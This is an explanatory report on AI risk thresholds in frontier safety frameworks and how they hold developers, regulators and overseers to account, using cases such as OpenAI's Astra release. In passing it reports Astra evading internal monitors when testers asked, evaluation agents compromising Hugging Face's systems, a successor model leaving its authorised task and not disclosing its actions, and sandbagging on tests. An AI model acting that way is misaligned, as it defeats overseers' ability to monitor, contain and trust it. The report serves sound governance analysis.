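# How AI risk thresholds hold developers, deployers, regulators and outside overseers to account

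## What is an AI risk threshold, and how can it hold anyone to account?

An AI risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much danger from an AI system a company or government will accept. The companies that train the most capable models publish these limits in safety frameworks, which describe how they test a model for severe risks and how they respond to bad results. Most frameworks cover a few dangers, mainly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. California and the European Union have since based legal duties on these frameworks. A threshold commits a company before it faces pressure to release a particular model, and it gives other people a standard to hold the company to.

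OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, applied to the company's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards (measures that lower risk, such as access limits and misuse filters) have "sufficiently minimized" the danger. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

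On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and in expert-led trials it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough and began the release two days later. The general version helps with defensive jobs such as reviewing code but refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI conceded that the limits would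 also block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

The threshold lets outsiders ask whether Astra fit the definition, whether the required safeguards were in place in August, while development went on, and why OpenAI thought them sufficient. The last question is the hardest to settle, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and decided what "sufficiently" meant. Without the threshold, outsiders would have known only that OpenAI held back a powerful model for some weeks and then released it. The threshold did not cause all of that delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

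Developers also hold models back without citing a published threshold. Later in September OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done, but Jain did not say what the bar was. In April Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it added in a footnote that its safety framework had not required this. A developer can be cautious without a threshold, and it can also release a model that has crossed one, so the threshold mainly affects how well other people can judge the decision.

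### Four kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. An outcome of concern is a named harm that a threshold is meant to prevent. Anthropic's definition for regulatory purposes, for example, includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage. Nobody can observe such an outcome before release, so developers and regulators measure something that comes earlier. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes four kinds of threshold by what they measure.

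A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers build a risky model with less computation, and some very large models are harmless. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

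A capability threshold is something a developer says a model must not be able to do unless further safeguards are in place. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is an example. Capability thresholds are the most common kind. The evaluation organisation METR found them in nine of the twelve published frameworks covered in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers can test for capabilities directly, as OpenAI did with Astra, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what access they have to it and how strong society's defences are. Koessler and colleagues observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and seldom asked how likely that was. Setting thresholds this way may also unintentionally allow much more risk in one field than in another.

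A risk threshold in the strict sense directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues sketch one for cybercrime, under which a new system may raise the chance of criminals causing a given sum in damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already set numerical limits like this. A single limit on average harm is often too crude. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year that 100 people die and a 1 in 100,000 chance that 10,000 people die both average 0.1 deaths a year, but a society may well tolerate the first and refuse the second. Regulators therefore tend to set a maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity.

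Risk thresholds are the only kind that directly limits what people care about, and they let people compare, say, cyberattacks and pandemics in the same units. But the risk is hard to estimate, because AI has little accident history, it may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the harm depends on how attackers and defenders behave. A developer that has to stay under a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set its capability thresholds at the points where the risk would become too high.

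Outcome-based thresholds start from a harm and work backwards to its possible causes. Meta's framework lists catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and describes threat scenarios that could lead to each one. A model reaches Meta's critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and Meta has committed to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk. The main advantage of such scenarios is that they stay useful as models change. However, they cover only the attacks that somebody thought of, and the word "uniquely" means that a model stays below the critical level if attackers could do the same with another tool.

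The field does not use these terms consistently. OpenAI's first framework used "risk thresholds" for what are capability thresholds under these definitions. The difference matters for accountability because a company can fully comply with a capability threshold without ever saying how much risk it accepts.

### What accountability requires

Scholars of public administration use "accountability" more narrowly than people who use it, as they often do, to praise openness or good conduct. The usual starting point is Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

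For Bovens, publishing information is not enough for accountability, since transparency does not guarantee that any particular body will examine it. Those who explain their conduct must also face possible consequences. These can be informal, such as damage to a career, and can come from someone other than the forum. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot punish it, so they rely on a parliament to act on what they find.

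A forum also needs a standard to judge against. Olsen, a political scientist quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes setting and applying standards in the definition of accountability. A threshold can help here because it is set in advance. Once a model is finished and a launch date is near, a company has strong reasons to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit fixed beforehand prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is too much. They add that the company is then tempted to bias the risk estimate instead, which it usually produces too.

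A threshold supplies only part of an accountability relationship. It does not give any body the right to ask questions, and it carries no penalty of its own. Test results stay with the developer unless it publishes them or somebody can compel it to. In the Astra case, OpenAI gave a fairly full public explanation within a month, including some unflattering facts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was sometimes able to evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. But OpenAI addressed these posts to the general public, which has no right to an answer. By Bovens's test, the posts provide transparency, which becomes accountability only where a board, regulator or court can take the matter further.

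### Who answers to whom

This report covers four parties. Developers train AI models. Deployers use them in their own products, services or operations, such as a bank that builds a customer assistant on another company's model. Regulators make and enforce binding rules. External overseers, such as auditors, independent evaluators and government testing institutes, check a company's conduct without being its regulator. One organisation can have two of these roles. For example, OpenAI trains Astra and also deploys it in ChatGPT.

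The developer answers first to itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. This arrangement counts as a forum in Bovens's sense, although everyone in it belongs to the company. The developer also answers to regulators where a law gives them powers, and to its customers through contracts and the risk of losing their business.

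Deployers answer to their own customers and regulators for a model they did not train and can only partly test. Regulators answer to legislatures, courts and voters. In the United States, the federal government has so far left much to the companies. Six developers signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits in September 2026. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach.

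External overseers resemble the audit offices Bovens describes, which can find fault but rely on others to act on it. Their access also depends heavily on the developer. OpenAI committed in August to having government agencies and "select" safety organisations test Astra, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies. Choosing the testers gives a developer considerable control over the testing. The developers are now also planning an overseer of their own. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modelled on the US self-regulator for brokers and investment firms.

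### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. These policies were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them. It would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and check how close its models were to them.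 It would go ahead with a model only if it judged that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, stayed below the thresholds. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. According to a note in the text, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold "has been breached".

The commitments on accountability are much weaker. Here the companies agreed to keep their other commitments, review their internal governance and assign roles and resources to this work. The text names no outside body that could demand an explanation and sets no consequence for breaking a commitment. On transparency, the companies agreed to report publicly on how they carried out the commitments, but they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to share more with governments "as appropriate"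 and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them.

At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the agreement but complained that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks closely or checked whether companies followed them, so a meaningless one might go unnoticed. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

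### The Frontier Model Forum's argument

In February 2025, just before the French summit, the Frontier Model Forum made the case that thresholds create accountability. The brief that sets out the four kinds of threshold also contains, in one short paragraph, an argument about developers, deployers and regulators alike. It comes to three claims:

- Thresholds make decisions inside AI companies more efficient, because the company has already settled what it is trying to prevent and how much risk it will take.
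- They help with whatever external oversight may be required, because overseers have a concrete standard to apply.
- Without them, decisions about safety measures may become "more ad hoc", and companies will find it difficult to weigh benefits against risks.

These claims need separate tests, since one can be true while another is false. A company might make decisions faster without telling outsiders any more than before. The Forum's brief offered no cases or data for any of the claims. The Forum also has a stake in the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) shows that its board is made up of those companies' staff. The organisations arguing that thresholds create accountability are largely the ones that write the thresholds and would have to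 answer for them. They may still be right, and they know better than anyone how release decisions are made.

The Forum says thresholds set concrete standards for "acceptable levels of risk", but of the four kinds, only risk thresholds specify such a level outright. The Forum considers these too difficult to apply to AI at present and favours capability thresholds as a workable compromise. A developer that releases a powerful model still accepts some risk, and a capability threshold doesn't specify how much. The Forum thinks that choosing the amount requires a discussion among many parties, while Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set it.

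## What must a threshold state before anyone can be held to it?

Whoever decides how much risk is acceptable must write that decision down in a form that others can check. A company that promises never to release a model that could cause a "catastrophic cyberattack" has not done this, because it could defend almost any release afterwards. It could argue that the attack was not a catastrophe, that it had seemed unlikely, or that the attackers would have succeeded without the model.

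To rule out these defences, a threshold has to state nine things: the outcome, its severity, the likelihood allowed, the period, the place, what counts as the model causing the harm, the evidence that settles the matter, the action that follows a crossing, and the person responsible. Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on defining risk thresholds, so they pieced together the main considerations from limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. AI companies cover some of the nine parts in detail and say almost nothing about others.

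### Outcome and severity

If a threshold doesn't name the outcome, the company and its critics can disagree about whether it covers a given event. Suppose criminals use a model to run thousands of romance scams at once. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, lists large-scale fraud among its cybersecurity outcomes. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds cover breaking into computer systems, so the scams would probably fall outside them.

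Severity is just as easy to dispute, but the law defines it more exactly than most companies do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says a new Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism uses these figures because frontier AI laws do.

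OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules, follows the legal figures closely. Its Preparedness Framework, which governs its own release decisions, sets a far higher threshold. OpenAI has been rewriting that document since August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) define the worst outcomes in words, without figures.

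| Document | Outcome of concern | Size |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Catastrophic risk from a frontier model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, including harm to which a model "materially" contributes | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in one incident |
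| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Severe harm in three fields of capability | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Existential threats, "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and the like | No general figure |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Listed outcomes, each with threat scenarios | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" for cyberattacks, with no figure |
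| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe" harm, and a lower grade of "significant" harm | No figure |

A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would be twenty times the legal figure but still far below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Whether this is the kind of harm OpenAI's thresholds exist to prevent therefore depends on which document one reads. OpenAI acknowledges that its definitions may differ, and it sets the higher bar to give the very worst risks the attention they deserve. A smaller gap is that OpenAI's version of the legal figure counts deaths but not serious injuries. A chemical release that killed 10 people and badly injured 300 would exceed the figure in the statute but not the one OpenAI prints, though OpenAI's broader phrase "severe harm" might still cover it.

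Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. This leaves it free to consider harms no legislature has thought of, but careful readers could disagree about whether an event had destabilised global systems. Anthropic is more specific about newly invented biological and chemical weapons, where it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

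Meta's scenarios are the most useful for testers. In one, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. In another, small cells of people with low or moderate skill succeed at complex chemical or biological work. A tester can build an exercise around either. But Meta never specifies how large a "significant" loss is. The Californian law does, but it leaves developers to work out how a model might cause that loss. A complete threshold must state both the size of the loss and how a model might cause it.

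The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers have no standard numerical definition of severity, and suggests tens of billions of dollars as a rough guide. It also cites the British government's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

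### Likelihood, period and place

Older industries set numerical limits on how often a bad outcome may happen, and Koessler and colleagues collected several of them. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

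AI companies mostly define their thresholds with adjectives. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind wants the remaining risk at "an acceptable level". Suppose a model raises a small team's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's wording would allow the developer to call the increase insignificant because the chance is still tiny, but it would also allow a critic to call it significant because the chance has grown tenfold.

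Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that a company's choice of safeguards implies a limit that most outsiders can't work out. They suggest a compromise for harms that are hard to measure, with the outcome in words and the likelihood in numbers. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. (How a company or regulator should choose such a figure is a separate problem.)

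A likelihood means little unless the threshold states the period it covers. A 1% chance each month comes to about 11% over a year, so a company that wants to stay within 1% a year needs a monthly limit of about 0.08%. Shorter periods need lower limits, which is why the aviation limit looks so much stricter than the nuclear ones. Campos and colleagues convert it to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying. As a yearly chance, that falls between the two British nuclear figures, although the industries count different things.

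If a threshold doesn't state the time period it covers, the company can point to a model's clean record over its first six months, while its critics count all the years people will use it. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI because it fits the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside that period.

Like the period, the range of harms a threshold covers affects how much risk a given number permits. US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from a blast. Each limit was 30 in a million, measured in expected casualties per launch. Regulators then replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, for all three hazards together. The total hardly changed, since the separate limits added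 up to 90 in a million. Keeping the old number for the combined hazards would have cut the permitted risk by two thirds, and applying the new number to each hazard would have more than tripled it.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI company with separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The total risk it accepts is roughly the sum of the three limits. It could double the risk it accepts in one field by splitting that field in two and giving each half the original limit. An outsider who looked only at the individual limits would see no increase.

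Deciding where harm counts is easier in industries whose accidents stay local. US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Harm from an AI model isn't confined to the area around its developer. If a developer in California sells access worldwide and somebody uses the model to shut down hospitals in Brazil, someone could argue that a threshold that doesn't mention location covers only harm in the United States. Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI thresholds may need to cover harm anywhere in the world.

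### What counts as the model causing the harm

Attackers might use one company's model to write convincing emails, a search engine to choose their targets and an older program to break in. Lawyers would begin with the "but-for" test, under which the model counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Koessler and colleagues treat this test as a minimum, because on its own it would include a vast number of cases in which the model contributed only marginally. One way to narrow it is to count only the direct effects of developing, releasing or using a model. This would include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI.

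Companies differ on how much a model must contribute to harm to meet a threshold. OpenAI's governance framework refers to risks that a model will "materially contribute" to mass harm. Meta mostly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. It uses the stricter phrase "uniquely enable" only in the part of its Critical level that covers releases whose risk it cannot reduce. This wording can determine whether a model meets the threshold when a rival's model could have provided the same help.

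For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. They would express it in absolute terms because percentages mislead. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The choice of baseline greatly affects the result, and companies can change the baseline.

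### Evidence, action and the person responsible

The date on which a model crosses a threshold can depend on the standard of evidence, as OpenAI's handling of Astra shows. When the company announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it was still testing the model and had not yet classified it as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI settled on that classification only in September. Astra therefore crossed the threshold in early August if failing to rule out a capability is enough, but more than three weeks later if positive evidence is required.

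The date matters because OpenAI has committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for that level. Whether August's partial pause was enough depends partly on which standard of evidence applied and partly on whether OpenAI's stricter controls were the ones the framework calls for. On the evidence question, OpenAI says in the governance framework that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. But it does not promise to do so every time, and it leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment".

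Safeguards raise the same question. A critical 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of many of the measures OpenAI lists against misuse but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

People who agree that a model has crossed a threshold may still disagree about what the company must do next. OpenAI's rules for High and Critical models are fairly definite. Meta will release a High or Critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to its "moderate or lower" level. For continued development of a Critical model, the only condition in Meta's summary is that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", with no number given. For each capability threshold, Anthropic lists its own plan beside a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. A reader who mistakes the recommendation for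 a commitment could wrongly accuse Anthropic of breaking it.

A threshold can require action short of a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing one could oblige a company to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

A threshold must also state who answers for the decision. Campos and colleagues recommend a named "risk owner" for each risk, with a board to oversee senior management and an independent audit team to challenge it. Meta comes closest to naming individuals. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk level and decide whether to release it. This makes it clear who should explain a bad decision, but it also means the risk rating isn't independent of the release decision.

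Google DeepMind tells outsiders less about who is responsible. Its framework assigns the key approvals to "the appropriate governance function" and says the company has clearly allocated responsibilities, but the short governance section names no person or post. A review of the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. If a release went badly, a parliamentary committee would have to find out who was in charge before it could question them.

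### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Suppose a company decides that releasing a model may add no more than 0.5 percentage points, compared with not releasing it, to the chance of a cyberattack that does at least $1 billion of damage. The limit covers attacks anywhere in the world over any 12 months. A panel of outside experts estimates the added risk, and a named executive signs the estimate. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company does not release the model until better safeguards bring the risk down to the limit.

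The experts believe that ten criminal groups are currently capable of trying such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. The experts then estimate that the new model, without safeguards, would double each group's chance to 2 in 1,000. This would raise the total to about 2%, an increase of about 1 percentage point, which is twice the limit.

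The company now adds safeguards such as misuse filters, user identity checks and account monitoring. The experts judge that these remove three quarters of the increase. That leaves about 0.25 percentage points, so the model passes.

Nobody wants to repeat this exercise for every new version of a model, and a capability threshold saves the company from having to. For small chances, the added risk is roughly the number of groups, times each group's original chance, times the increase the model brings, times the share of that increase that gets past the safeguards. If the model multiplies each group's chance by *m* and the safeguards remove a share *s* of the increase, the limit becomes:

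10 × 0.001 × (*m* − 1) × (1 − *s*) ≤ 0.005

This simplifies to (*m* − 1)(1 − *s*) ≤ 0.5. With no safeguards, *m* can be at most 1.5, so the company needs safeguards once a model raises the groups' chances by more than half.

| Effect of the model on each group's chance | Added risk without safeguards | Share of the increase that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 0.5 points | None |
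| 2 times | About 1 point | Half |
| 3 times | About 2 points | Three quarters |
| 5 times | About 4 points | Seven eighths |

The last step is to turn "1.5 times" into something a tester can observe. Campos and colleagues propose a structured survey asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised criminals' chances by a given amount. In this example, the experts might choose a set of practice break-ins on well-defended networks, and a model that could complete them would have crossed the capability threshold. Fixing any two of the risk limit, the capability and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. The safeguards in the example would be just enough for a model that tripled the groups' chances, and a stronger model would need better ones.

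The calculation also gives critics specific assumptions to dispute. They might argue that there are twenty capable groups, in which case the model adds about 2 points without safeguards and 0.5 with them, which leaves no margin. Or they might accept the number of groups but doubt the filters. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, reported after an expert meeting that people can use risk models like this to see what risk a system poses, not just whether it has a harmful capability, and whether a safeguard makes an attack less likely or less damaging.

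Real estimates would be much less certain than these, and outsiders may struggle to check them. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use the calculation to inform the capability threshold but not to determine it. A company with good reason to distrust the estimate might reasonably depart from the result, but if it publishes the calculation, it has to explain why it did so.

### Harms that nobody named

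When thresholds name specific outcomes, harms left off the list may end up with nobody responsible for them. Andrew Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, calls these "orphan risks", and the main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those efforts were real, but Maynard points out that they had no published threshold and no response fixed in advance.

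In May 2026 the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's governance framework. Californian and European law had begun to influence the list by then, and Maynard sees little sign that the danger itself had suddenly grown. Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". From the documents of four companies, Maynard identifies four filters that tend to determine which risks stay on a company's own list: how measurable the risks are, how severe they are, how easily somebody can audit them, and how much managing them hurts the company's ability to compete. Severity is a much better reason to prioritise a risk than its effect on competition, but the public can't easily tell which filter removed a risk.

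Manipulation's return to the list has not done much for accountability so far. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Google DeepMind goes a little further and sets a capability level for manipulation in its own framework, though it also labels this exploratory.

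There is still a good case for a short list. Some responses in these frameworks are drastic, including a halt to development. A company that attached them to every possible harm would either stop work constantly or stop taking its thresholds seriously. The Frontier Model Forum would reserve them for risks with four features: AI makes the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen suddenly or be impossible to reverse. OpenAI adds that it must be able to measure the relevant capability. A short list also focuses testing on a few questions that experts can examine thoroughly. The Forum notes that countries broadly agree about these dangers, which isn't true of, say, offensive speech.

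But these criteria leave out some very serious harms. Meta accepts that a catastrophe may unfold too gradually to meet its criteria, and it leaves such cases to its other safety processes. MIT's expert survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ranks competitive dynamics among the most severe risks from AI. No test of a single model could measure the effects of a race between companies, so a list of dangerous capabilities is poorly suited to covering them.

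OpenAI already has a middle way for dangers that it takes seriously but can't yet measure well. It keeps a second list of them, called "research categories", and publishes how it might respond to each. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans to either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume the worst plausible score. Persuasion is not on this second list either, but OpenAI could add it, with a named official and regular public reports on what its monitoring finds, without inventing a number first.

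## Does a threshold help a developer decide faster and better?

The Frontier Model Forum claims that a threshold makes decisions more efficient for a developer's own staff. Suppose a model does alarmingly well at designing pathogens in tests six weeks before a planned launch. A company that set a threshold a year earlier, when no launch depended on it, doesn't have to argue about how much danger is acceptable while customers wait for the product. It still has to establish whether the model is over the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

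A threshold also lets engineers prepare early. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft can require rebuilding a company's computer systems, so the work has to start long before a test shows the need for it. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI begins preparing safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. For AI that speeds up AI research, the High level serves partly as advance notice, because OpenAI wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety and security work that the Critical level will require.

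Koessler and colleagues describe three more benefits. First, a company with a limit has to act on its risk estimates, when it might otherwise record a worrying one and carry on. Second, it can spread its safety effort consistently. If the limit for each danger is an added risk of 0.5 percentage points a year, and the estimates are 0.9 for cyberattacks and 0.2 for biological weapons, the next safety engineer should work on cyberattacks, even if biological weapons seem more frightening. Third, nobody can relax the standard after seeing the result.

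These arguments are about limits on risk. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which can still force action and stop people from moving the standard. But capability thresholds do much less for consistency, since they can allow more risk in one field than in another.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, governed the release of Astra. A decision under it begins with automated tests. Each test has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Because a determined attacker may get round a model's refusals, testers use a version that hardly ever refuses, and they give it the best available tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

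A high score can mislead too. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

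Staff put such results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which compares them with the definitions of High and Critical. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as trials by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out how harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing, or changes such as narrower access. It also considers comparable models that other companies have already released.

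| Who | Power over the decision | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Rates the model, judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation | OpenAI's leadership, which can also decide without the group |
| Leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive names) | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board |
| Board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Can demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different course | Nobody under the framework |

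The advisory group cannot block a release, and OpenAI says explicitly that it has no power to "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Only the board could stop a chief executive who was determined to release a model. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches.

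OpenAI published four posts about Astra's cyber capabilities and safeguards between 7 August and 3 September. None mentions the group's advice, so readers of the posts can't tell whether the leadership followed or overruled it.

### Two cases in which a threshold drove the decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a policy that tied a model's abilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed the third set, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out, although it had done so for every earlier model. Its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold.

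Anthropic therefore switched on the ASL-3 protections, which included filters that block help with these weapons in real time and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. On the same day it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them, because it could show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic based both decisions on the written threshold and the rule for doubtful cases, though it has since rewritten the policy. Anthropic also said that having the protections in place early makes releases simpler, because it takes longer to establish which side of a threshold models are on as they approach it.

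OpenAI had no binding rule for doubtful cases, but it handled Astra in much the same way. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of strong results, it concluded that Astra might be Critical. The next day it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and tests, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August many Astra projects were still on hold until staff could move them into more secure computing environments, with safety research given priority. OpenAI said it applied the strictest controls because Astra might be Critical, so the threshold prompted them.

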